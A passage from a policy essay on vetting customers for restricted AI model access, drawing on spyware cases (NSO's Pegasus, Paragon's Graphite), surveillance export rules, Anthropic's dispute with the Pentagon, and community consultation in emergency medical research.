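Totals have the opposite weakness, because they don't show who bears the harm. At the workshop, Herington warned that risks often fall on people who are already worse off, while the benefits go to people who are doing well. This is partly true of open-source software. Large companies build products on free libraries, and when a model finds hundreds of flaws in those libraries, the companies' customers get safer software while unpaid volunteers do much of the work of fixing them. A reviewer who only added up the benefits and burdens would approve nearly every scan. If she also considered the burden on volunteers separately, she might approve a scan only if the applicant pays for the repairs.

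Some ratings will be wrong even if the reviewer avoids all these mistakes, and she can only learn which by checking what happened. Kimmelman wanted researchers to track and report harms to third parties. A developer could similarly compare a sample of approved applications with their results after six months. If the library researcher had predicted that the volunteers would fix five flaws a month and they fixed two, the reviewer could have him report flaws more slowly, and be more sceptical of the next applicant who said volunteers could keep up.

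## Vetting customers who want the tools for surveillance

Any harm the library researcher or the hospital's testers caused would mostly be accidental. A customer who wants to watch people has targets from the start, and when that customer is a government, checking its identity reveals almost nothing about those targets.

Krzysztof Brejza was running the election campaign against Law and Justice, then Poland's ruling party, when someone infected his phone with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. According to Brejza, the intruders took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and national television aired altered versions of them to discredit him.

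The bureau would have passed every identity check that OpenAI or Anthropic runs. It was a real public body with a legal mission that most people would support. Identity checks catch impostors, so they would not have protected Brejza from a genuine agency. Such an agency can seize phones, order companies to hand over records, and classify the evidence afterwards. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that one student's phone in Serbia was infected with spyware after the authorities took it during police questioning.

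Commercial spyware is the closest thing to a test of whether vetting such customers works. Spyware companies sell to governments, at least one has published its vetting procedure, and outside researchers have examined some of the targeted phones.

### What NSO Group checked

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes how the company vetted customers for its spyware. The company scored each customer's country from 1 to 100, using outside indices of press freedom, the rule of law and corruption, among other measures. In 2021 it raised the minimum score from 20 to 25. It also kept a list of 58 countries it would not sell to. It then graded the deal by product, the agency's mission and where the agency could use the spyware. Riskier deals required more research, such as searches of the local-language press and a legal opinion on the country's surveillance law.

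The contract limited the use of Pegasus to cases of terrorism and serious crime. Unless local law already covered these points, the customer also had to get written approval from an independent authority, set up a complaints procedure for outsiders, and tell NSO about any misuse. For riskier customers, NSO could add inspections, a cap on the number of phones targeted, or a ban on certain targets.

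The review cost NSO money. From 2021 to 2023, NSO rejected about 10% of potential new deals on human-rights grounds, and it estimated that these made up roughly 35% of the value on offer. If both figures cover the same deals, the average rejected deal was nearly five times as large as the average approved deal.

The people at NSO who decided whether to sell to a customer had an interest in the sale. Three executives made the decision as a committee, and one of them ran the client business. A board committee could veto risky deals, but its members included the chief executive and the company's top lawyer, and NSO described only one of the five as independent. Nobody on either committee had the job of arguing for the people whose phones the customer would hack.

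The country score also measured the wrong thing, since an average for a whole country is little help in judging one agency in the months before an election. Poland, Spain and Italy rank above most of the world on indices like these, yet researchers have found spyware on the phones of activists or politicians in all three.

### Who the targets were

In 2021 journalists obtained a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected in at least ten countries. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes how more than 80 journalists used the list to document misuse in India, Mexico, Morocco and elsewhere. A number on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone, but for some people there was also forensic evidence. An examination of the phone of Jamal Khashoggi's fiancée found that someone had hacked it a few days after Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi,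 a Saudi journalist, in 2018. NSO denied that its technology had been used on Khashoggi or the relatives the journalists asked about.

Brejza's case is not a fair test of NSO's full vetting procedure because it comes from the 2019 election, before NSO adopted the procedure in April 2020. Recent cases in Serbia offer a fair test. Starks reports that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, found 14 people targeted with spyware in the run-up to local elections in March 2026, including a member of parliament. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed Pegasus on the phone of one student activist, where it had been installed without any action by the student. Investigators can rarely identify which customer used Pegasus, and they did not do so here, but that customer had a working copy six years after the procedure began.

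According to NSO, between January 2021 and the end of 2023 it received 39 reports of possible misuse, opened 19 investigations, and suspended or dropped six customers. It had 56 customers in 31 countries at the end of that period. So roughly one customer in ten that had passed the vetting later lost access because NSO thought it might be systematically abusing the product.

The true share could be higher, because the vast majority of recent allegations came from the press and rights groups rather than NSO's own monitoring. The company cited a fall in reports as a sign that its compliance programme worked, but a fall could also mean that fewer victims found out. That claim has since become harder to check. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* notes that NSO's January 2026 report gives no figures for customers rejected or dropped, or even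 a total number of customers.

These cases don't give a rate of abuse per target, because researchers mostly examine the phones of activists, journalists and politicians, and agencies keep their successes secret. NSO quotes an unnamed European client who used Pegasus to find the right moment to free hostages, and some such stories are probably true. But the cases do show that careful vetting still lets through customers who spy on their critics.

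### How Paragon's Italian contracts ended

Paragon Solutions, another spyware company founded in Israel, sold its product Graphite to Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies under a contract that explicitly banned using it against journalists and human-rights activists, according to L'Indipendente (2025).

At the end of January 2025, WhatsApp warned seven Italian users about the Graphite spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and activists from Mediterranea, a charity that rescues migrants at sea. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italian intelligence, investigated. According to its *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), committee members read the full series of authorisations and renewals, each with its own reasons, and searched the spyware's records at the agencies'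 offices.

COPASIR found that the agencies had used Graphite on the activists lawfully. According to International IDEA (2025), it reasoned that the agencies had targeted them over suspected irregular immigration, not their human-rights work, and that a prosecutor had approved every target. This made Paragon's clause nearly useless. The clause put human-rights activists off limits, but the agency could choose to describe Luca Casarini of Mediterranea as a suspect in an immigration case and target him on that basis. The Italian group Osservatorio Nessuno (2025) points out that the state watched him on and off for at least five years, with few results.

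COPASIR also concluded that the agencies had not targeted Cancellato. That June, Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025) reported that someone had targeted another Italian journalist with Graphite. Italian prosecutors have since confirmed that activists and a journalist were among the targets, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. COPASIR found that Paragon's contracts did not prohibit customers from targeting Italian phone numbers, so a foreign customer could have been responsible.

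Both sides claim to have ended the relationship. *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025) reported on 6 February that Paragon had pulled out. A minister denied it the following week, according to ANSA (2025). On 14 February the agencies and Paragon agreed to suspend the use of Graphite. According to COPASIR, the agencies then decided to terminate the contracts. Paragon, quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, says it offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and cancelled the contracts when they declined.

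The accounts do agree that Paragon proposed a check of the system's logs and that the agencies refused. Intelligence sources told Decode39 that the check would have been "invasive" and "unverifiable", and so incompatible with national security. An intelligence service has good reason not to show a foreign company whom it is watching, but the refusal prevented the only party with a commercial reason to find abuse from looking for it.

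Paragon has not been consistently helpful either. Violante (2026) reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that Italian prosecutors had been investigating for over a year and that the company was not answering the requests they sent through Israel. Ending the contracts protected future targets from one customer but did not establish who had hacked Cancellato.

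### What the sellers could see

NSO maintains that its customers operate Pegasus and that it cannot see in real time whom they target. Pegasus logs every operator's actions, including the phones they chose, and NSO says customers cannot alter the log. NSO can read the log only with the customer's permission. If a customer refuses to cooperate with an investigation, NSO can suspend that customer and use a remote "kill switch" to disconnect Pegasus from every phone it is on.

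The need for permission makes NSO's answers to victims less reliable. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked about the hacking of a staff member, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that its "existing" customers had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a former customer might have done it, or that NSO's information might be incomplete because its investigations depend on customers' cooperation.

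NSO may have been able to do more than it admitted. The Record reported that NSO executives, in sworn testimony released during WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company, described customers as playing only a small role in getting Pegasus onto phones. NSO told CyberScoop that it still maintains that only clients operate the system and that its staff cannot see the intelligence gathered. Both accounts could be true, because software can deliver an infection without any employee seeing the target's name. But if the seller's system delivers the infection, it can also check the number first. Pegasus already compares each phone with a list of forbidden ones and uninstalls itself if it finds a match. The list protects only people someone thought to add, and journalists may not want to give their numbers to a spyware company.

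Paragon could see even less. According to COPASIR, the database of information about targets is on the customer's premises and Paragon cannot open it. A separate audit log, also on the customer's servers, records every operation, including visits by Paragon's technicians. The customer can delete information about targets but supposedly cannot change the log. Osservatorio Nessuno doubts this, because anyone with enough control over a server may be able to tamper with its contents. Months had also passed before COPASIR inspected the records, and the group argues that only an independent forensic examination could settle the question.

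Both companies could cut off a customer but could not find out on their own whether they should. An AI developer can usually learn more, because the model runs on its own servers or a cloud company's and it can keep the requests. It loses this advantage if a government runs the model on its own classified network. The developer then knows about as much as Paragon did, and should not rely on monitoring when deciding whether to approve the customer.

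### Rules that make a seller consider targets

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies. Other rules and guidance deal specifically with surveillance. Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers exports of surveillance technology, and the European Commission published guidelines on it in October 2024. The US State Department issued guidance for American sellers in September 2020. In April 2025 a group of governments agreed on the Pall Mall code of practice for states, part of a diplomatic effort that France and the United Kingdom launched in 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools.

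| Rule | Who must check | What they must ask | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Any business | Could this customer use our product to violate people's rights? What do those people, or independent experts, think? | The company should use its influence to prevent the harm, and consider ending the relationship if it has none |
| EU Article 5 and the Commission's guidelines | The exporter, then a national authority | Could the product watch people covertly? Does the buyer intend it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law? | An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authority, which can require a licence and refuse it |
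| US State Department guidance | American companies selling to foreign governments, or to private bodies close to them | How could someone misuse the product? What is the agency's record? Do the country's surveillance laws meet international standards? | The company should redesign the product, add safeguards or decline the sale |
| Pall Mall code | Governments that support it | Is our own use lawful, necessary and proportionate, and who oversees it? Do the companies we buy from act responsibly? | The government should investigate abuse and use its purchasing and export rules against irresponsible sellers |

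Of these, only the EU regulation is binding. The Commission's guidelines explain how to apply it, and the other three documents are voluntary. The American guidance dates from the first Trump administration, so a company should check whether the State Department still endorses it. The EU may also amend its regulation.

Article 5 has three gaps that matter for AI. It covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes a general language model but might include a phone-tracking product built on one. It applies only to exports from the EU, so it doesn't cover a French company's sale to the Polish police. And an exporter has to notify the authority when it is "aware" of a forbidden use, so the people targeted get little protection if the seller didn't look hard for one. To close this last gap, the guidelines recommend that exporters examine the product's capabilities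 and the buyer's record before selling.

Compulsory licensing is not enough either. Pegasus needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry. The ministry has refused NSO several times, and it requires the buyer's government to sign a declaration on how it will use the product. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told The Record that Israel had nonetheless approved sales to Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, among others. A licensing state has its own diplomatic reasons to approve a sale, and the people targeted are usually not its citizens.

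Voluntary codes can also give undeserved credibility to those who cite them. In its January 2026 report, NSO cited its engagement with the Pall Mall Process as evidence of responsible conduct. French and British officials told The Record that they had not invited the company, and that a company can make a submission without respecting human rights. Amnesty International thought Italy's handling of the Graphite affair cast doubt on the country's commitment to the process. If a customer of an AI company points to a code that it or its government has signed, the reviewer should ask what the signatory changed as a result.

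The Guiding Principles may be the most useful of the four for an AI developer, even though nobody enforces them. They apply regardless of the product's intended use or the victim's nationality, and they cover harm a customer does. They also recommend that companies consult the people who might be harmed. Where that isn't possible, as with secret targets, they suggest consulting independent experts, including human-rights defenders. A developer could ask Citizen Lab about an interior ministry before approving it as a customer, without naming any target.

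### What AI companies forbid, and the exception for governments

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter about surveillance than any of these rules. It forbids customers to track a person's location, communications or associations without consent, including by analysing records that have already been collected. It mentions facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations. Customers also may not use Claude to build better surveillance tools, or to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. The analyst who drew a shape around a clinic and followed one phone home would break these rules, even if she had bought the records legally.

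So would a detective tracing a kidnapper's phone to find an abducted child. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic allows itself to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm.

The exception is reasonable in principle, but it removes the protection where targets need it most, because governments, which can arrest people, may negotiate for tracking that ordinary companies are refused outright. Anthropic makes the judgement itself, and the policy does not require it to publish the adapted terms, consult anyone outside the company or record how the change could affect targets. Even a short public notice that a government has an exception for location tracking would help, because journalists and lawmakers in that country could then ask how the government uses it.

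OpenAI's terms for government cyber work leave a similar opening for records that an agency already holds.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its demand for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its contracts.

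Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic applied for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

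The courts were asked to rule on retaliation and supply risk, not on whether mass surveillance with AI would be lawful. But the dispute also raises the question of who should set the limits, and the government says elected authorities and courts should, not vendors. Voters choose the people who write surveillance law, and judges decide whether an agency has broken it. Anthropic's executives are not elected and do not see the intelligence that might justify an operation. If every supplier could add its own conditions, what the military may do would depend on which company won the contract. A supplier might also withdraw its product during an operation.

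This argument is persuasive about individual operations. A review team in San Francisco should not decide whether a particular suspect is dangerous enough to follow. The argument is less persuasive about the terms of sale, because when a company declines to help with something, the government can still pass a law, buy from a competitor or build its own system. Law also changes more slowly than technology. An agency that lawfully bought a million people's location records in 2015 could not have read them all, but an AI model can.

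The argument also depends on courts hearing about abuse, but people who don't know they are under surveillance cannot sue. The argument is strongest when whoever approves the surveillance gains nothing from it. In Italy, a prosecutor approved each target and members of parliament later read the files. One can disagree with their conclusion about Casarini, but people outside the agencies did examine the case. In Poland, the surveillance of Brejza helped the party in power, and deferring to the elected government would have left the decision to the people he was campaigning against.

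The Pentagon case also shows that whatever lets a vendor stop abuse gives it power over a government's operations, a conflict that vetting cannot remove. NSO presents its kill switch as a human-rights safeguard, but the American government treated a supplier's influence over its product as a danger, and the Italian agencies objected to a supplier inspecting their logs. One way to reduce the conflict is to give the power to intervene to a state official outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a judge, who could read the logs and order the agency to stop.

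### Who speaks for foreigners

Anthropic sought an assurance about the surveillance of Americans. In his statement on the dispute, Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Even if the Pentagon had agreed to everything Anthropic asked for, a teacher in Nairobi whose phone records an American analyst gave to Claude would have gained no protection.

The government's argument leaves her out too. She cannot vote in American elections, and the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches mostly does not cover foreigners abroad. Her own government might object on her behalf if it knew and cared, but some governments would welcome the information. So neither the company nor the elected government it was arguing with had a reason to consider her interests.

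There are good reasons for a stricter rule on domestic surveillance than on foreign surveillance, though they do not justify having no rule on foreign surveillance. A government can use domestic surveillance against its opponents to stay in power, as Brejza believes his did, and it can arrest the people it watches. Nearly every state spies abroad, sometimes to prevent attacks, and a company that refused all foreign intelligence work would be refusing to help prevent them.

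Contracts for the spyware Graphite exclude the phone numbers of some countries, which gives people a crude form of protection by nationality. Osservatorio Nessuno concluded that a state has to pay to get its citizens onto the exclusion list and called this extortion, but the passage it quotes from COPASIR shows only that Italy was not on the list. Either way, a person's safety depends on how well her government bargains with a spyware company.

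An AI developer could instead require a named suspect or specific threat, a written reason and an end date for every individual target, wherever that person lives. President Biden's 2022 order on American signals intelligence already required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate whatever the target's nationality, so the idea is not new to intelligence agencies. The developer could still separately ban all bulk surveillance of a customer's own population.

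### Questions for the customer

If a national police force applies to use a restricted model to search phone-location records for kidnappers, the reviewer already knows who the applicant is, so she should focus on how the force chooses and treats its targets.

She can start by asking the force which law allows the search, which crimes it applies to, and whether it covers records bought from a data broker as well as those obtained with a warrant. The force should be able to name the law without revealing any operation. "All lawful purposes" is a bad answer because it includes everything the law does not yet forbid. If the force cannot identify a law, she should refuse.

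Next she should ask who authorises each target. An independent judge is best, and a prosecutor who answers to the governing party is weaker. She should also ask how many requests that person refused or narrowed last year. A low number can mean the police prepare their requests well, but if it is zero out of several thousand, she should ask to see how long the authoriser spends on each. If nobody outside the force approves targets, she could still offer help that does not involve tracking people, such as translating lawfully seized documents.

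Limits on targets need more care with AI than with spyware. A Pegasus licence caps the number of phones a customer can infect, but a single question to a model can cover everyone in a city. If the police search a week's records from 40,000 phones for one kidnapper, and the model wrongly flags one innocent phone in a thousand, it will flag about 40 innocent people. The contract should limit how many people's records the model may read, how long the police may keep them, and what an officer must verify before acting on a match. It should also name groups who need extra protection, such as journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. Given the Casarini case, it should require someone outside the force to decide who belongs to these groups.

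The reviewer then needs to know where the logs are and who can open them without the force's permission. NSO's arrangement fails this test because it requires the customer's consent just when the customer has most to hide. Instead of reading the logs itself, the developer could agree with the force, before granting access, on an inspector with the necessary security clearance and a right to examine the logs after any credible complaint. The logs should be kept on a server that the force does not control, or the inspector should at least receive regular copies, so that nobody can rewrite the record before an inspection.

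Finally, she should ask what happens after abuse, and whether the force can describe a case in which it disciplined officers for misusing databases. A force that claims never to have had any misuse probably has not looked for it, since large organisations with access to private records nearly always have some. The contract should suspend access automatically if the force blocks an inspection, so that the vendor does not have to decide what to do in the middle of a scandal, as Paragon did. It should also require the force to preserve the evidence when access ends. Otherwise a customer caught spying on a journalist could agree to stop and then delete the records, leaving the journalist with no way to learn what it took.

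## Consulting communities whose members cannot each consent

A reviewer can question a police force that applies for access, but not the 40,000 people whose phone records the force will search after the next kidnapping, because nobody knows yet who they will be. Doctors who test treatments for cardiac arrest have the same difficulty. They can't ask patients for consent beforehand because they can't predict whose heart will stop. Since 1996 the United States has let researchers enrol such patients without consent in some studies, if they first consult the communities the patients will come from.

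### How the emergency exception works

*Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, sets strict conditions. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers must need a study to find out whether the new treatment works. The patients must be too ill to consent, the treatment must need to start before anyone could consent for them, and there must be no reasonable way to identify them in advance. The study must be impracticable without the exception and must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit.

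Researchers must also try to reach a relative while there is still time to treat the patient, so that the relative can consent or object. They must tell the patient about the study as soon as they can, and the patient may then leave it. An independent committee monitors the results.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes community consultation from public disclosure. Consultation is a two-way exchange in which researchers explain the study to local residents and people likely to need the treatment, and the IRB considers their opinions before it decides. For disclosure, researchers use advertisements, leaflets and news stories to tell as many people as possible about the study before it starts, and they publish the results afterwards. A legal notice or a letter to specialists is not enough for disclosure. By that standard, OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages describing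 their access programmes are weak disclosure, because hardly anyone except applicants would read them.

### What researchers did for a trial of two sedatives

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes one consultation in unusual detail. The trial compared ketamine and etomidate, two common sedatives, in 2,365 patients who urgently needed a breathing tube. Each of the six participating American hospitals had to carry out at least four consultation activities from a menu the coordinating hospital had written.

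Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. They also held nine town halls, which 156 people attended, and nine small-group sessions, which 82 people attended. In each small-group session, people who had been through critical illness, or had cared for someone who had, spent about two hours discussing one part of the study with the researchers. The hospitals had invited more than 200 local groups to the town halls and small-group sessions, so attendance averaged roughly one person per group invited.

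About 96% of those surveyed thought the trial was important, and 92% either agreed with enrolling patients without consent or were indifferent to it. Separate figures for those two groups would be more informative. The trial was also easy to accept, since doctors already gave both drugs to millions of patients a year.

Lewis and colleagues used the comments to revise documents for patients and to train staff in how to approach families. But they did not keep a running record of the changes, so they can't say how much the consultation altered the study.

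A smaller consultation at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had a clearer effect. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes four focus groups with 27 people. Participants suggested that patients who later objected to their enrolment should be able to withdraw their data. The hospital's IRB wanted this too, but federal rules did not allow it, partly because patients who did badly might withdraw more often and distort the results. The compromise let patients withdraw only the data from procedures carried out after staff had spoken to them.

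Nobody came to the Mayo trial's first public meeting. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) reports that 49% of respondents to an earlier American survey had said they would attend such a meeting. The Mayo focus group whose members had no tie to the clinic was more sceptical than the three whose members had one. An AI company that consults mainly its own users should likewise expect less scepticism than it would find among non-users.

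### Which question people answered, and which people

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected the surveys that researchers had sent to the FDA over about two decades, covering 27 trials and 42,448 people. Approval depended heavily on which question people were asked.

| What the survey asked about | People asked | Approved | Objected |
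|---|---|---|---|
| Running the trial in the respondent's community | 14,267 | 86.5% | 7.7% |
| Enrolling the respondent without consent | 34,671 | 73.0% | 15.7% |
| Enrolling a member of the respondent's family | 6,428 | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| Enrolling people without consent in principle | 16,995 | 58.4% | 24.8% |

Respondents in different trials answered different questions, so differences between the respondents may explain part of the gap. The wording also varied, sometimes between hospitals in the same trial. Some respondents were asked whether they would "want" to be enrolled and others whether they would "be okay with being included".

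A developer consulting patients about security testing at their hospital should ask both whether they approve of it and whether they would accept a 2% chance of losing tomorrow's appointment so that a tester could look for weaknesses. The second question would be more informative, because patients would probably answer the first more favorably. The developer should use the same wording everywhere and publish the answers to the two questions separately.

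The people researchers surveyed also differed demographically from the patients they later enrolled. Among those whose race was known, African Americans made up 16.4% of all survey respondents (16.7% of those in the United States) but 29.3% of patients enrolled at American sites. Men were 42.9% of respondents and 65.6% of patients. Surveyed groups with more African Americans or more men tended to approve less, so the surveys underrepresented the people who seemed most likely to object. However, Feldman and colleagues mostly had totals for whole groups and could not tell how individual African Americans or men had answered.

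They suggest weighting answers to match the people a trial is likely to enrol. Suppose 80% of women and 60% of men approve. With 57.1% women and 42.9% men, as in the surveys, overall approval is

$$0.571 \times 80\% + 0.429 \times 60\% = 71.4\%.$$

With the proportions in the trials, 34.4% women and 65.6% men, it is

$$0.344 \times 80\% + 0.656 \times 60\% = 66.9\%.$$

Weighting lowers the total by only 4.5 points. The developer would benefit more from knowing that 40% of men do not approve and asking them why. Weighting also assumes that the men who answered think like the men who didn't, which is doubtful if distrust kept some men from answering.

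### Whether disclosure reaches the people who need it

The PAMPer trial gave injured patients blood plasma during air transport to hospital. Researchers publicised it beforehand through radio, newspapers, random telephone calls, websites, leaflets and YouTube, and anyone who did not want to take part could request a bracelet that said so. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports later interviews with 93 patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site. None had learned of the trial through the publicity or known about the bracelets, and 8.6% said they would have opted out.

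The interviews took place a median of 3.5 years after enrolment, and nearly half of the respondents didn't remember the enrolment. Some had probably seen an advertisement and forgotten it, but an opt-out bracelet protects only people who remember to ask for one.

The sedative trial relied more on social media. Its advertisements there got 1.2 million views for $8,291, though a view may mean only that someone scrolled past. At the five hospitals that counted clicks, about 1.4% of views led to a click.

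A hospital that announces security tests on its website should assume that most patients will not see the notice. Publishing it is still worthwhile because journalists and patient groups may read it. But the hospital can't rely on patients to protect themselves, so someone has to print the next day's appointments as a backup.

Campwala and colleagues also found that opinions depended on how the trial turned out. At first, 81.7% of respondents agreed with using the exception for PAMPer. Agreement rose to 84.9% when they heard that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 72.0% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. A developer that asks about testing only after a year without accidents will probably get a more favorable answer than one that describes a crash first.

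### Whether a community can consent

Under the FDA's guidance, consulting a community does not amount to getting its consent, and a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. In practice, though, consultation can come closer to consent. At UT Health San Antonio, the IRB first approves an emergency study "in principle", meaning it will probably give full approval if consultation shows "a positive consensus in the community".

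David Buchanan writes on research that communities help to run. In a passage that Steel quotes, he argues that researchers must never treat individuals merely as a means to an end, and that communities should likewise have "the collective right to decide if they want to participate". If he is right, the American system falls short, because researchers can hear every objection and still go ahead.

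Steel thinks that communities do have this right, and that in a democracy they already exercise it through legislatures and officials who answer to them. No pedestrian can forbid a neighbour to drive, for example, but a town can set speed limits. On this view, researchers who obey a legitimate state's laws already have the community's permission. Steel accepts that consultation can improve a study and show people more respect, but researchers may weigh these benefits against cost and delay, which they could not do if they were seeking consent.

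Steel accepts that a state can treat a group so badly that it can't speak for that group, but thinks we should reserve that conclusion for severe cases. Democracies often neglect minorities, and every state has marginalised groups. If that were enough to cancel a state's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, food safety and fire risk.

It is also hard to say who belongs to the community. Steel discusses a French trial of an antibiotic that gay men could take to prevent sexually transmitted infections. French gay men as a group had an interest in whether the trial went ahead. But if the drug made bacteria more resistant, it could affect everyone in France who has sex. Similarly, if a hospital's patients had a right to decide on security tests there, so might its nurses, the local ambulance crews, and the patients of the next hospital, which would have to take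 more people if the first hospital's systems crashed.

Steel's argument is more convincing for medical research in a working democracy, but Buchanan is right that consulting people does not give them the power to decide. A developer that consults a patient council and then does as it likes should not claim that patients approved.

### Where no law decides, or people live abroad

Steel's argument depends on a state having decided the question. US officials enforce detailed regulations on medical research. The laws relevant to AI model access include laws against breaking into computers and US restrictions on some exports. But a law against break-ins does not settle how many missed scans are acceptable when the hospital has agreed to the test.

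Steel answers that obeying a legitimate state's general laws is enough until the state requires something more. That is plausible when a legislature has had years to consider an activity and has left it alone. It is much less plausible for tiers that developers introduced in 2026 and have already revised, because a legislature that has barely heard of a practice hasn't meaningfully permitted it.

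A panel that the developer invites has no authority to give that permission either. But consultation is worth more here because the people affected have had so little say by other means. Steel makes a similar point about research with weak democratic oversight.

The argument is weaker for people abroad. Steel expects researchers to follow the law where they work, but a flaw in the image library could affect phone users in nearly every country, and no legislature represents them all. If an American analyst searches the phone records of the teacher in Nairobi, obeying American law does not justify the search to her. Kenya can make laws on her behalf, but foreign spies usually break the laws of the country they spy in.

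Steel compares a group that no state can speak for to an unconscious patient with no known relatives. Doctors should wait if the patient may wake soon and the choice depends heavily on his values, but treat him if waiting is dangerous and almost anyone would want the treatment. Steel's example of the second situation is research in poor countries on roof coatings that reflect sunlight and keep houses cooler, since hardly anyone wants to suffer from heat.

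This gives a developer a rough test. Repairing the image library is like cooling the roofs, because almost no one wants a phone that strangers can break into. The developer does not need to poll the world before approving the repair, though it should still ask the volunteers who will do the work. But people in Nairobi could reasonably disagree about whether any safety gained by searching the city's phone records was worth the intrusion. Steel thinks genuine doubt about what a fair democratic process would decide counts strongly against going ahead.

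### The European duty to ask

Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires an organisation to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way likely to endanger people's rights. Under paragraph 9, it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". SMIT's *Where are the Missing Data Subjects* (2024), a policy brief from the Free University of Brussels (VUB), treats this as a possible way for the public to help decide whether the processing is desirable at all.

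The paragraph has large exceptions. Seeking views must not compromise commercial interests, public interests or the security of the processing, and a company that tests hospital servers could plausibly invoke all three. The organisation also decides, at least at first, when asking is appropriate. Utrecht University's *Obtaining, Consulting, and Dealing with Data Subjects’ Views of the Processing* sensibly suggests that an organisation should probably ask people if its use of their data is controversial or would surprise them, but that asking is unlikely to improve anything if they would expect the use, such as delivering a pizza. By that standard, the testing company should probably ask patients, since most people would be surprised to have a stranger try to steal their medical file, even for a good reason.

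The EDPB (2026), the board of European data-protection regulators, has drafted a standard form for these assessments, with a heading for the views of the people concerned. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template*, the form records those views, where appropriate, before the organisation formally decides whether to proceed. The EDPB asked for comments by 9 June 2026 and planned to finalise the form afterwards.

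The American emergency rule is stronger because an independent board must be satisfied that consultation will take place. Article 35(9) covers many more activities, but only people whose personal data an organisation processes. It could help patients whose records are on the hospital's server, but not someone whose phone uses the image library, because the researcher never handles that person's data.

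### Choosing what to consult on

A developer should consult communities on the rules for a tier and leave individual applications to its reviewers. Consulting on each application would reveal the customer's identity and take far too long, whereas one rule can apply to hundreds of customers. For example, the developer might ask whether Red Team customers may test live hospital systems during clinic hours, how many flaws a customer may report to a volunteer project each month, or which defenders should get priority when reviewers are short of time.

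A developer should also say at the start what the people it consults can change. Steel describes a trial of an HIV prevention drug planned in Cambodia in the early 2000s. The organisers held many public meetings with the sex workers they hoped to enrol. The workers' union wanted insurance that would continue after the trial, but the NIH could not commit money beyond the trial's end. The team looked for a solution out of public view, and people at the meetings felt stonewalled. The Cambodian authorities cancelled the trial after a public controversy. A developer that will never name its customers, for example, should tell people so before the first meeting.

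### Finding the people to ask

To find the people at risk, the FDA suggests that researchers look up the last 50 to 100 patients who came to the emergency room with the condition under study and note characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. A developer could do the same with the last 100 customers it approved for a tier, noting whose systems they worked on and who relied on those systems. If 30 worked for hospitals, the developer needs to hear from patients. If another 20 scanned open-source software, it also needs to hear from the volunteers who maintain that software.

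The FDA also asks researchers to consult people in the area where the study takes place and the group at risk, which may differ. For hospital tests, people in the area include nurses, receptionists and ambulance crews. The group at risk includes anyone with an appointment, but missing one matters more to someone who needs dialysis three times a week than to someone having a routine eye test, so the developer should make a particular effort to find dialysis patients.

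Going to meetings that people already attend works better than calling new ones, as Mayo's empty room suggests. Small paid sessions are worth holding for difficult questions, especially with people who have been through a cyber attack on their hospital. At least one session should be with people who have no connection to the developer or its customers.

### Deciding what to tell them

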